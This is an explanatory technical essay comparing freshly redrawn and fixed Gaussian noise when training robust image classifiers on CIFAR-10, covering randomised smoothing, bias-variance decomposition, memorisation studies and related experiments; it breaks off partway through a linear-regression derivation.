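# Randomised smoothing and fixed-noise training for robust image classifiers

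## Two ways to train an image classifier on noisy pictures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way can be accurate on new pictures, but a change too small for a person to notice may turn a right answer into a wrong one. One of the simpler remedies researchers have tried is adding random noise to the training pictures. The programmer can draw new noise every time the network uses a picture, or draw the noise once before training and reuse it throughout.

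CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, including plane, cat, frog and truck (Sato, Nishimura and Yokoi, 2015, *APAC*). Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A picture is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1.

Training uses the pictures in small groups called minibatches. For each minibatch, the computer calculates a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are far from the labels, and then shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compared the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128 pictures and 200 epochs. To measure how much models trained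 on different pictures differ, they split the training set into two halves, so each network learned from 25,000 pictures.

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to a picture, chosen by an attacker who can examine or query the network, that cause it to make an error. Their size depends on the norm used to measure them. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand pixels by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A typical ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1.

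The best-known defence, adversarial training, runs an attack at every training step and trains the network on the result. Adding random noise takes much less computation because it requires no search for the worst perturbation, and Cohen and colleagues mention earlier proposals to use it to supplement or replace adversarial training.

### The two procedures

Both procedures add Gaussian noise to the picture. For each of its 3,072 numbers, the computer draws a value from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level, and adds it to that number. Yu and colleagues then clip the results, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

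Training on fresh noise runs as follows:

1. Take the next minibatch of clean pictures.
2. Draw Gaussian noise at level σ for every picture in the minibatch, add it and clip.
3. Update the weights on the noisy minibatch, then throw the noisy pictures away.
4. Return to step 1 until the last epoch is over.

Training on fixed noise moves the draw out of the loop:

1. Draw Gaussian noise at level σ for every picture in the training set, add it, clip, and store the noisy pictures in place of the clean ones.
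2. Take the next minibatch of stored pictures.
3. Update the weights on it.
4. Return to step 2 until the last epoch is over.

The two methods need not differ in any other way, although Yu and colleagues also saved their fixed-noise pictures as JPEG files, which compresses them slightly. The distinction is older than its use with Gaussian noise. Sato and colleagues separate off-line data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training pictures before training and reuses them throughout, from on-line augmentation, which makes a new altered copy at each step and uses it only once. They repeat a claim from earlier work on image recognition that on-line augmentation does much better, probably because the very large number of samples makes overfitting less likely.

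With 25,000 pictures and 200 epochs, each network processes 5 million noisy pictures during training, counting repeats. Fresh noise makes all 5 million different, with 200 versions of each original, while fixed noise produces only 25,000 different pictures, each repeated 200 times. Both methods require the same amount of computation and the same number of weight updates (196 per epoch, about 39,000 in all).

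The two procedures also minimise different quantities. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th picture and its label, $\ell$ for the loss and $n$ for the number of pictures. Fresh noise leads towards weights that minimise an average over all possible noise:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

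Fixed noise removes the average. Each picture has its own $\delta_i$, which stays the same throughout:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i).$$

Both formulas leave out the clipping. Fresh noise only approximates the first formula, because two hundred draws per picture are a thin sample of a space with 3,072 dimensions. But memorising any one of those draws doesn't lower the loss later, because that noisy picture never appears again. A fixed-noise picture recurs every epoch with the same noise, so a large network can lower its loss by fitting that noise.

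### How large the noise is

The noise in these experiments is large. The squared length of a Gaussian draw is a sum of 3,072 independent terms that each average σ², so the length is close to σ√3072, or about 55.4σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 13.9. With so many terms, the sum stays near its average, and nearly all draws have a length between 13.3 and 14.4. Clipping reduces the length to about 13.3 for an even mid-grey picture and about 9.8 for an all-black one, where it removes every negative noise value.

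An attacker's perturbations are far shorter than the noise. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, an eighth that of the unclipped noise. One with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 is 1/28 as long as the noise. For the 8/255 perturbation, the gap is wider when measured by the largest change to any single number (ℓ∞), which is 0.03 for the attacker and usually around 0.9 for 3,072 noise draws at σ = 0.25.

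Two fresh noisy copies of the same picture are also far apart. The difference between two independent draws has a noise level of √2 × 0.25, so the copies are about 19.6 apart before clipping. The 200 noisy versions of one cat picture are therefore too spread out for the network to treat as a single point.

The length of the noise can be misleading, though, because noise at σ = 0.25 typically moves the picture by only 0.25 along any one direction chosen in advance. Nearly all of its length lies in the other 3,071 directions, whereas an attacker puts the whole perturbation into a direction that does damage. A network may therefore classify noisy pictures well and still fail on a chosen perturbation a small fraction as long as the noise. Cohen and colleagues offer one possible explanation for why noise might still help: large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones. Their explanation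 applies to a classifier that adds noise during both training and prediction.

### Training on noise and voting over noise

Randomised smoothing is the best-known method that uses fresh noise, and it has two halves. The first is training: the programmer trains a network, the base classifier, on noisy pictures. The second comes at prediction. Given a picture $x$, the method makes many noisy copies, runs the base classifier $f$ on each, and returns the class that comes up most often. The result of the vote is the smoothed classifier,

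$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the computer estimates them by counting votes over a finite number of copies. The vote makes it possible to prove that perturbations smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, cannot change the answer.

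The training and voting halves of randomised smoothing can be separated. The vote needs only a function that returns a class, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about how that function was trained, so one could take a vote over a network trained on fixed noise or on clean pictures. However, according to *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, which examines the training half, a smoothed classifier performs well only if its base classifier has learned from noisy data. A vote among answers to noisy pictures is of little use if the network is guessing on every one of them.

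Averaging over altered copies can also improve accuracy when no proof of robustness is sought. Sato and colleagues trained networks on pictures that they randomly scaled, shifted, flipped and warped, and argued that prediction should use the same random alterations as training. Their rule averages the logarithms of the network's class probabilities over many altered copies of the test picture. On CIFAR-10 it improved the error rate of a convolutional network by 9.72%. That figure does not carry over to Gaussian noise, because the alterations were deformations, but it shows how much of a method's performance can come from the prediction step.

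The literature uses the name "randomised smoothing" loosely. Yu and colleagues define it as adding Gaussian noise to each minibatch, which is only the training half of the method, and they measure the trained network's output on a single test picture. Their "randomized smoothing" curves therefore describe a base classifier. A reader could easily mistake them for evidence about the smoothed classifier, which may behave quite differently. It is safer to keep the name for the whole method and to use "training on fresh noise" when no vote takes place.

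### Bias, variance and the point where a model just fits

Accuracy on test pictures is a single number, and two classifiers can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. The bias-variance decomposition splits the error in two. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a different training set $T$ from the same source. For a test picture $x$, the network trained on $T$ returns a list of class probabilities, $f_T(x)$. The label $y$ is a list of the same length with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The risk is the expected squared error:

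$$\text{Risk} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_T\, \| y - f_T(x) \|_2^2 .$$

Now write $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_T f_T(x)$ for the average prediction over all those networks. The bias is the squared error of this average, and the variance is the typical squared distance of a single network from it:

$$\text{Bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \| y - \bar f(x) \|_2^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_T\, \| f_T(x) - \bar f(x) \|_2^2 .$$

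Many textbooks call the first quantity the squared bias. The two quantities add up to the risk. We can show this by writing $y - f_T(x)$ as $(y - \bar f(x)) + (\bar f(x) - f_T(x))$ and expanding the square. The cross term is zero because it contains the average of $\bar f(x) - f_T(x)$ over training sets, which is zero by the definition of $\bar f$.

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, the picture shows a cat, and training is equally likely to produce either of two networks. One gives cat a probability of 0.9 and dog 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. The average prediction is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, so the bias is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Each network differs from the average by 0.2 on both classes, so the variance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The two networks have risks of 0.02 and 0.50, and the mean risk, 0.26, is the sum of the bias and the variance. On CIFAR-10, a network that always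 gave every class a probability of 0.1 would have a risk of 0.9, all of it bias.

High bias means the networks make the same errors, so averaging their answers would not help. High variance means each network's answers depend on chance details of its own training set. With fixed noise, those details include the noise, because each training picture has the same pattern of speckles every time the network sees it. Fresh noise is also random, but much of that randomness can average out over 200 epochs.

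How closely a network can fit such accidents depends on its capacity. A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example with almost no error. Older statistical advice was to avoid this, because a model flexible enough to fit everything also fits the noise. Yet large neural networks routinely interpolate and still do well on new pictures. Researchers who trained models of increasing size found that test error first falls, then climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit its data, and then falls again. This pattern is now known as double descent. The usual explanation for the peak is that a model that can barely fit the data has very few ways of doing so, so the fitted function bends sharply to match individual examples and has high variance, meaning it changes a great deal when the examples change. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and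 training tends to find a smoother one.

Adding noise to the training pictures can bring a model to the point where it barely fits them, just as shrinking the model can. Yu and colleagues define the robust interpolation threshold as the smallest perturbation size at which the error on perturbed training pictures exceeds 2%. For fresh noise, they measure that error by adding random noise at the training level to the training pictures. If double descent is the right comparison, variance should peak near this threshold as the noise level rises. It does with fresh noise, but with fixed noise it only increases.

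### What released code does

In software, the choice between the two procedures can depend on where the programmer puts the line of code that generates the noise. *How to add noise to inputs as a function of input* is a question on the forum of PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The user had put the noise in a transform, a function that runs each time the program fetches a picture, so the same picture came back with different noise every time. The user wanted the noise to stay the same. A reply suggested drawing one large array of Gaussian noise when the program sets up the dataset, with an entry for every picture, and adding the matching entry at each fetch. For 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, such an array takes up about 300 megabytes.

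The randomised smoothing code that Cohen and colleagues released separates training from voting. Their instructions are to train a network with "Gaussian data augmentation", using the script train.py, and then build the smoothed classifier from it. The voting code, in core.py, makes copies of the input, adds a separate draw of noise to each copy and counts the classes that the base classifier returns. "Gaussian data augmentation" could describe either training procedure. Yu and colleagues, who cite this work as the precedent for their own training step, redraw the noise for every minibatch.

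IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documents a classifier in *art.estimators.certification.randomized_smoothing* with separate methods for training (fit), voting (predict) and computing the certified radius (certify). By default, the noise level is 0.1 and the vote uses 32 copies. The documentation for fit lists the training data, minibatch size and number of epochs, but does not specify when the noise is added.

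Version 1.10.2 of the toolbox fixed a bug in the smoothing classifiers so that they "correctly apply Gaussian noise", according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.10.2*. The entry does not describe the fault, which could equally have been noise drawn only once before fitting, noise at the wrong level, or no noise at all. According to the notes copied in Safety's *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, version 1.15.0 reworked how the PyTorch smoothing classifier loads its data during fitting, and version 1.16.0 added three variants of randomised smoothing. The notes give no details of when the noise is drawn. Anyone relying on a particular version can check whether it redraws the noise by comparing the noisy copies of one training picture from two successive epochs.

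## A controlled experiment on bias and variance

Yu and colleagues trained the same network on the same pictures with fresh noise and with fixed noise, and measured bias and variance at each noise level. They were mainly interested in adversarial training, and used the two kinds of noise as comparisons to find out which ingredients of adversarial training produce its odd pattern of errors. An adversarially trained network can classify nearly all its training pictures correctly, even under attack, and still make many errors on clean test pictures. It makes more of these errors as the training perturbations get larger.

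Two intuitions about this gap predict opposite changes in variance. If training on perturbed pictures works as regularisation (pressure towards simpler functions), it should raise the bias and lower the variance. If it instead forces the network to draw a jagged boundary between classes that bends around every perturbed picture, the variance should rise, because different training pictures would produce different boundaries. Both predict lower test accuracy, but measuring bias and variance separately can tell them apart.

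### The network and the noise levels

Yu and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design. It has about 36 million weights, more than a thousand for each of the 25,000 training pictures. Training lasted 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights shift at each update, started at 0.1 and was divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They also used a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each shift over into the next, and a weight decay of 0.0005, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero.

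They ran nine noise levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. They describe these values as noise variance, σ², in the main text but label the plot axes "sigma". The two readings agree at 0 and 1, but a setting of 0.5 would mean a standard deviation of 0.5 if the values are σ and 0.71 if they are σ². The ambiguity doesn't affect whether a curve rises steadily or rises and then falls, so it matters only to someone who wants to reuse a particular setting.

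At σ = 1, little of the picture remains. The noise pushes about 62% of mid-grey values outside the range from 0 to 1, and clipping sets them to 0 or 1. After noise and clipping, a black value averages 0.32 and a white one 0.68, so the contrast between them falls to just over a third of its original value, and the image is heavily speckled.

The two procedures are statistically the same in the first epoch, because each gives the network 25,000 pictures with independent noise. They differ only from the second epoch onward. Any systematic difference between the finished networks must therefore come from the 199 epochs of repetition or from a difference in file format, discussed below.

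### Estimating variance from two networks

By definition, variance is an average over many training sets, and there is only one CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues made do with two random halves of it, training one network on each. Call the networks' outputs for a test picture $f_1$ and $f_2$. The estimates for that picture are

$$\widehat{\text{Risk}} = \tfrac12\big(\|y-f_1\|_2^2 + \|y-f_2\|_2^2\big), \qquad \widehat{\text{Variance}} = \tfrac12\|f_1-f_2\|_2^2, \qquad \widehat{\text{Bias}} = \widehat{\text{Risk}} - \widehat{\text{Variance}},$$

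and the computer averages them over the test set. The factor of one half in the variance is there because both networks stray from the true average. If the expected squared distance of one network from that average is V, two independent networks are on average 2V apart in squared distance.

The two models from the earlier example give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for a picture whose true label is (1, 0), and the estimated risk is again 0.26. Their outputs differ by 0.4 on each class, so the squared distance between them is 0.32 and the estimated variance is half of that, 0.16. Subtracting the variance from the risk leaves an estimated bias of 0.10.

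In the earlier example, the same two models had a variance of 0.08 and a bias of 0.18. They were the only two networks that training could produce, so their mean was the true average. Here they are a sample of two from a vast number of possible networks. A sample's mean is usually closer to its members than the true average is, so the variance calculated around it tends to be too small. With two networks it is, on average, half the true variance, so the estimator doubles it.

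The bias estimate simplifies to the product of the two models' errors, summed over the classes. Here that is (0.1 × 0.5) + (−0.1 × −0.5) = 0.10. The estimate is therefore large when two networks that share no training pictures make the same mistake.

One pair of networks gives only a rough estimate, so the published procedure repeats the random split K times and averages the results. Yu and colleagues never give a value for K, and neither do the instructions in *BiasVariance-AdversarialTraining*, the code repository of the user yaodongyu. The instructions describe log files with a "trial" column beside those for bias and variance, which fits repeated splitting. But they list no commands for either kind of Gaussian noise, only for adversarial training and the simplified problems described below. A single split requires up to 36 networks (nine noise levels, two procedures, two halves), so a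 small K would be understandable, but it would make small bumps in the curves unreliable.

The instructions also don't specify whether the program drew the fixed noise once for all 50,000 pictures or again for every split. Either way, the two networks in a split have independent noise, because they share no pictures. But if the program drew the noise only once, using more splits would average out the chance effects of how the pictures were divided, but not those of that particular noise draw.

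### Four regularities, and two that fixed noise breaks

For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues let the attacker change each number by at most ε/255, with ε running from 0 to 20. Each attack took ten small steps in directions that raised the loss. They found four regularities:

1. Bias rises steadily with the size of the perturbation.
2. Variance first rises and then falls.
3. Variance peaks near the robust interpolation threshold.
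4. Bias is the larger part of the risk.

Regularisation explains the rising bias but not why variance rises at first. The jagged boundary explains that initial rise, but not why variance later falls. The bias is also high even where the training error is close to zero, which is surprising because a model that fits its training data almost perfectly usually has low bias and high variance. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training itself regularises the model strongly.

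The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on ten classes from the larger ImageNet collection, with a different network for each. It held when the perturbation's ℓ2 length was limited, when a decomposition of the cross-entropy loss replaced squared error, and when training stopped at epoch 100. Early stopping moved both the variance peak and the threshold to a smaller perturbation, which is some of the study's better evidence that the two are linked.

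Early stopping lowers only variance, so it does not reduce bias, the larger part of the error. Increasing the network's width factor from 1 to 20 also reduced variance but, past a certain width, did little to reduce bias. Extra unlabelled images lowered both, and starting from a network already adversarially trained on other data mainly lowered bias. Yu and colleagues tested all these remedies on adversarial training at ε = 8, but none on training with noise.

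All four regularities hold when fresh noise replaces the attack. With fixed noise, bias and variance both rise all the way from 0 to 1, so the variance has no peak near the threshold. The table shows which regularities hold in each case, including two simplified problems that help in interpreting the result.

| Training | Bias rises steadily | Variance rises, then falls | Variance peaks near threshold | Bias dominates |
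|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, pictures | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fresh noise, pictures | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed noise, pictures | yes | no | no | yes |
| Adversarial, box example, up to 5 dimensions | yes | no | no | yes |
| Adversarial, box example, 10 or more dimensions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adversarial, logistic regression | approximately | yes | yes | yes |

The curves differ in height as well as shape. The vertical axis for bias, variance and risk runs to about 0.5 for fresh noise and about 1.2 for fixed noise, and the axis for error rate runs to about 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. These are axis limits, not readings of individual points, but they suggest that the risk under heavy fixed noise is at least twice that under heavy fresh noise.

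If the risk with fixed noise does go above 1, it is worse than the 0.9 of a network that gives every class the same probability. But the fixed-noise networks have an error rate of about 70%, so they classify roughly three in ten clean pictures correctly, three times the rate of guessing. Both can be true if the networks are confident when they are wrong, because a wrong answer given with full confidence has a squared error of 2.

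### Whether redrawing is the ingredient that matters

Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation must keep changing to produce the same four regularities, but it need not be adversarial. Gaussian noise produces them when it is redrawn during training but not when it is kept fixed. The paper calls an attack's adversarial choice of perturbation its adaptivity, and the continual change in the perturbation its dynamic nature.

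The comparison of fresh with fixed noise supports the second conclusion well, because little else changes. The first conclusion holds only for the shape of the curves. Adversarial training and fresh noise reach their variance peaks on different scales. The adversarial perturbation is measured by the largest change to any input value and the noise by its standard deviation, and the noise vector is many times longer than the adversarial perturbation. The curves therefore don't show that the two methods protect a network equally against attack.

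The comparison omits a fourth combination, adversarial perturbations calculated once before training and then kept. If those also failed to produce a peak, the case for redrawing would be stronger. If they did produce one, adaptivity would matter after all, at least when the perturbations stay the same from epoch to epoch. Wu, Xia and Wang, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, give a reason to expect the distinction between fixed and redrawn perturbations to matter for attacks too. They examined how sharply a network's loss under attack rises when its weights shift slightly. Earlier studies, which used adversarial examples prepared in advance, had missed a link between a gentle rise and robustness on new images. Wu and colleagues found the link by generating the examples anew. But they used the two kinds of example to measure networks, not to train them, so their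 work doesn't test the fourth combination either.

The simplified problems show that redrawing alone doesn't produce a peak in variance. In the box example, the data are points in a square, classified by which side of the diagonal they lie on, with no points in a narrow strip along the diagonal. The attacker may move each of the 20 training points anywhere within a small box around it. This is the standard picture of adversarial training in two dimensions, and the intuition about jagged boundaries is right here. The trained boundary winds between the boxes, its path changes with each random set of 20 points, and variance only rises as the boxes grow. There is no peak even though the attack reruns at every step, as on CIFAR-10, but one does appear with 20 dimensions and 200 points.

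Yu and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to changing perturbations in many dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The pattern doesn't seem to require a deep network. Logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of the inputs, also shows the variance peak in 100 dimensions, although its bias dips slightly before it rises.

Logistic regression also complicates the word "redrawn". For this model the worst perturbation of ℓ2 length ε has an exact formula, and the loss on an example $(x, y)$ with weights $\theta$ becomes

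$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-y\langle x,\theta\rangle + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2}\big).$$

Nothing in it is random. The perturbation changes during training only because the weights change, whereas fresh noise would change even if the weights stayed fixed. In both cases, the network can't permanently lower its loss by memorising one perturbed copy of each example. This is a narrower and more plausible reading of "dynamic" than a requirement that perturbations be randomly redrawn. The next section covers the mathematics of noise, which gives this reading firmer support.

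### Weak points in the noise comparison

Yu and colleagues saved only the fixed-noise pictures as JPEG files, so the timing of the noise was not the only difference between the two methods. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off their finest detail. Independent noise on every pixel is mostly fine detail, so the fixed-noise networks probably trained on somewhat less noise than the nominal level. Less noise should make the task easier, so this reduction is a poor explanation for their higher risk. But compression could also have left blocky traces that a network learns to rely on and that clean test pictures lack. Storing the noisy pictures uncompressed would remove this doubt.

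A more serious gap is that the plots don't locate the threshold for fixed noise. For fresh noise, Yu and colleagues plot the error on noisy training pictures, which shows where the threshold is. For fixed noise, they plot only a "standard" training error, their usual term for error on clean pictures. So the plots don't show whether the fixed-noise networks ever stopped fitting the noisy pictures they were memorising.

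If the networks could still fit all 25,000 stored pictures at σ = 1, the missing peak is less puzzling. By analogy with double descent, variance should rise as long as a network can fit every picture and fall only once it can't, so variance would still be rising at σ = 1. The networks would not have reached the threshold where fitting fails, and the missing peak would not be evidence against a link between that threshold and the peak.

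*Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which networks reached zero training error on inputs of pure noise. Networks can presumably also fit pictures with heavy noise added. Raising σ above 1 would then be unlikely to produce a peak, because even extreme noise leaves every stored picture distinct and so memorisable. Shrinking the network or training for fewer epochs would be a better test. Either could bring the threshold within range, and if a peak appeared there, fixed and fresh noise would differ only in degree.

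Yu and colleagues also measured bias and variance on clean pictures, without a vote. At high noise levels, neither procedure trains the network on pictures that look like the test pictures. This mismatch may explain part of the rise in bias for both kinds of noise. Testing on noisy pictures, or testing a smoothed classifier, could give curves of a different shape. Yu and colleagues report no certified accuracy for either kind of noise.

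The estimator also mixes variance from two sources, because the two networks in a pair are trained on different pictures and with different noise. We can't tell from the result how much each contributes. Training two networks on the same 25,000 pictures with separately drawn fixed noise would isolate the effect of the noise. If most of the extra variance remained, memorised speckle would be the likely cause.

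The noise comparison lacks the checks that make the adversarial results convincing. It uses only CIFAR-10 and WRN-28-10, with half the usual number of training images. The steady rise with fixed noise is large and probably not specific to CIFAR-10. The position of the peak with fresh noise is less certain, because steps of 0.125 can locate it only roughly.

### Reusing pictures instead of noise

In a related experiment, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared networks trained on 50,000 pictures 100 times with networks trained on 5 million different pictures once. CIFAR-10 is too small for this, so they produced 6 million artificial pictures in its style with a generative model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. The artificial pictures were similar enough to the real ones that a WRN-28-10 trained on 50,000 of them classified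 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

They measured soft error, which is one minus the probability the network assigns to the right class. They stopped each comparison when the training error of the network with reused pictures fell below 1%. Up to that point, the two networks had nearly the same soft error on test pictures, although one had trained on a hundred times as many different pictures. Across 500 randomly generated network designs, the two networks' final soft errors were often within 3% of each other.

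A hundred repeats of a picture do little harm, yet 200 repeats of a noise pattern leave a large gap between fixed and fresh noise. The stopping rule probably accounts for some of this difference. Nakkiran and colleagues claim that the two networks stay close only until the one with reused pictures has fitted its training set, after which it hardly improves while the other continues to. Yu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs regardless, and a network that can fit its noisy pictures would probably have fitted them long before the end. Heavy noise also makes the 25,000 stored pictures a much poorer sample of what the network needs to learn, and Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps with small training sets and without data augmentation.

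Nakkiran and colleagues also examined ordinary augmentation by random cropping and flipping. In their example, it barely changed how fast a network learned from unlimited new pictures, but it made a network with reused pictures take longer to fit its training set, which gave test performance longer to improve. Fresh noise probably causes the same delay. Nakkiran and colleagues add that a good augmentation should not destroy the pictures. Noise at σ = 1 nearly does. The delay and the destruction together would give low variance and high bias, which is what Yu and colleagues measured at high levels of fresh noise.

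Some of the extra variance with fixed noise may come from overconfidence rather than more frequent disagreement between networks. Training to convergence on reused pictures makes the weights grow, and the network's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, on test pictures as well as training pictures. With new pictures at every step, the probabilities stay more spread out. Variance measured by squared error is very sensitive to this difference. If two networks output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), they predict different classes and their estimated variance is 0.04. If they output (1, 0) and (0, 1), they still predict different classes, but their estimated variance is 1. Counting how often the two networks in a pair predict different classes would separate the two effects.

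Stopping the noise experiment early would be informative for the same reason. If the fixed-noise and fresh-noise networks had similar variance when the fixed-noise network first reached 1% training error, the damage would have to come from later training. Yu and colleagues describe early stopping only for adversarial training.

### Augmentation before and during training, in forecasting

The most direct comparison of off-line and on-line augmentation outside this work is in time-series forecasting. In *Online Data Augmentation for Forecasting with Deep Learning*, Cerqueira, Santos and colleagues (2024) used 3,797 monthly and quarterly series from six data sets on subjects such as industry and tourism. They trained three kinds of network with seven ways of making altered copies, including jittering, which adds Gaussian noise to each value.

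In their on-line procedure, every minibatch has 32 original series and one new altered copy of each. The off-line procedures make either one or ten copies per original, or enough to equal the total that the on-line procedure makes. The error measure compares the forecast's average error with that of a simple rule that repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, so lower is better. Averaged over all the combinations, the results were:

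| When the program makes the copies | Average error |
|---|---|
| During training, one new copy at each use | 1.0835 |
| Before training, one copy per original | 1.0921 |
| No copies | 1.1160 |
| Before training, ten copies per original | 1.1355 |
| Before training, same total as on-line | 1.1662 |

On-line augmentation ranked first, but the table overstates the benefit of redrawing. Half of every minibatch is genuine in the on-line procedure, whereas only one series in eleven is genuine with ten stored copies of each original. The genuine share is far smaller in the last row, which matches the on-line total of 32,000. For the 203 quarterly series from the first of the forecasting competitions that Cerqueira and colleagues used, this takes about 158 copies of each. The poor results for many stored copies may come from this dilution and have little to do with keeping the copies fixed.

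The first two rows are the fair comparison, because both use equal numbers of originals and copies. In that comparison, redrawing lowers the error by 0.8%. For jittering alone, it lowers the error by 2.1% with one kind of network, by 1.0% with another and hardly at all with the third. One fixed copy was still better than none on average.

These effects are small compared with the one on CIFAR-10, as expected given how the settings differ. The default jitter was 3% of each series' standard deviation, so there was hardly any noise to memorise. The networks also trained on the clean originals throughout, whereas both of Yu and colleagues' procedures replaced the clean pictures. The effect has the same direction in forecasting as in image classification, but the forecasting results provide little evidence about its size.

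### Networks that memorise random inputs

A network that sees the same noise pattern 200 times may learn the pattern itself, and experiments on random inputs show that networks can do this. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* replaces the pixels of every image with Gaussian noise but keeps the labels, so a network can only get the labels right by remembering which noise goes with which label. Accuracy on new noise stayed around 0.5, the rate of guessing between two classes, because nothing a network had learned about one set of noise applied to another. To measure memorisation, the experiment also tested the networks on training inputs with 5% or 10% of the values shuffled, which still share most of their structure with the originals. Adding layers and randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout) both reduced memorisation.

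Real pictures with added noise are a milder case, because the network can learn patterns in the pictures themselves. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) examines datasets in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the data replaces some fraction of the inputs. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised individual ones. Some forms of regularisation hindered memorisation but had little effect on learning from real data.

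This suggests that a network trained with fixed noise would first learn the shapes that cats share, which appear in thousands of noisy pictures. It would memorise the speckle of individual pictures only once those shapes no longer helped lower the loss. This order fits the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that the harm from reuse comes late in training. Fresh noise at moderate levels could also be described as regularisation that hinders memorising but spares real learning, though the 2017 experiments did not compare it with fixed noise.

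*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counts forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies a training picture it had previously classified correctly. When a random 20% of CIFAR-10's training pictures received Gaussian noise with ten times the spread of the data, their pattern of forgetting resembled that of pictures with wrong labels. That noise level is roughly 2.5 on the scale used here, well above any level in Yu and colleagues' experiment. A picture this noisy helps the network about as little as a false label does, and the network has to learn it as an exception. The result is comparable to fixed-noise training only if each picture kept the same noise throughout.

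Most experiments on memorisation show little about redrawing because they keep their inputs fixed. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that a series of well-known studies with random labels trained without data augmentation. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) covers some studies that used it. In those, simple augmentation made it harder to tell from a network's behaviour whether a given example had been in its training set, which is a common test for memorisation. The survey concludes that augmentation reduces memorisation and that the mechanism still needs systematic study.

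The remaining measurements come from outside image classification. *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (2023) examines networks that generate medical scans. Models trained without augmentation memorised 59% of their training scans, and models trained with it memorised 41%. The paper attributes this to augmentation reducing how often a scan recurs in identical form, which is also how fresh noise differs from fixed noise. But it compares augmentation only with no augmentation. A third group of models, trained on a fixed set of augmented copies, would have shown whether the reduction came from the variety of the copies or from generating new ones throughout training.

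*Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tests networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, and varies the level of Gaussian noise on the numbers that describe each node. On the MUTAG data set, the share of graphs that the network memorised rose from 2.2% at a noise level of 0.1 to 18.3% at 0.3 and 33.3% at 0.5. On BZR, it rose from 9.2% to 27.7% and then fell to 15.9%. The MUTAG figures fit the idea that noisier examples are harder to learn from shared patterns, so the network has to memorise them one by one. The BZR figures suggest that more noise does not always mean more memorisation, even though the variance of Yu and colleagues' fixed-noise networks rose throughout.

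## What theory says about fixed and redrawn noise

Experiments show that networks can memorise noise, but they don't explain why redrawing it should change the shape of a variance curve. Linear regression is simple enough that the effect can be calculated exactly. The model multiplies each of the d numbers in an input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is $w \cdot x$. Training picks the weights with the smallest squared error over n examples.

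### Fresh noise acts as a penalty on the weights

Add noise δ to an example $(x_i, y_i)$, and the model's error becomes $(y_i - w\cdot x_i) - w\cdot\delta$. Square this and average over all possible noise. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The last term, $(w\cdot\delta)^2$, averages σ² times the squared length of the weights, because the noise on each input number is independent and contributes σ² times its own squared weight. Summing over the examples gives

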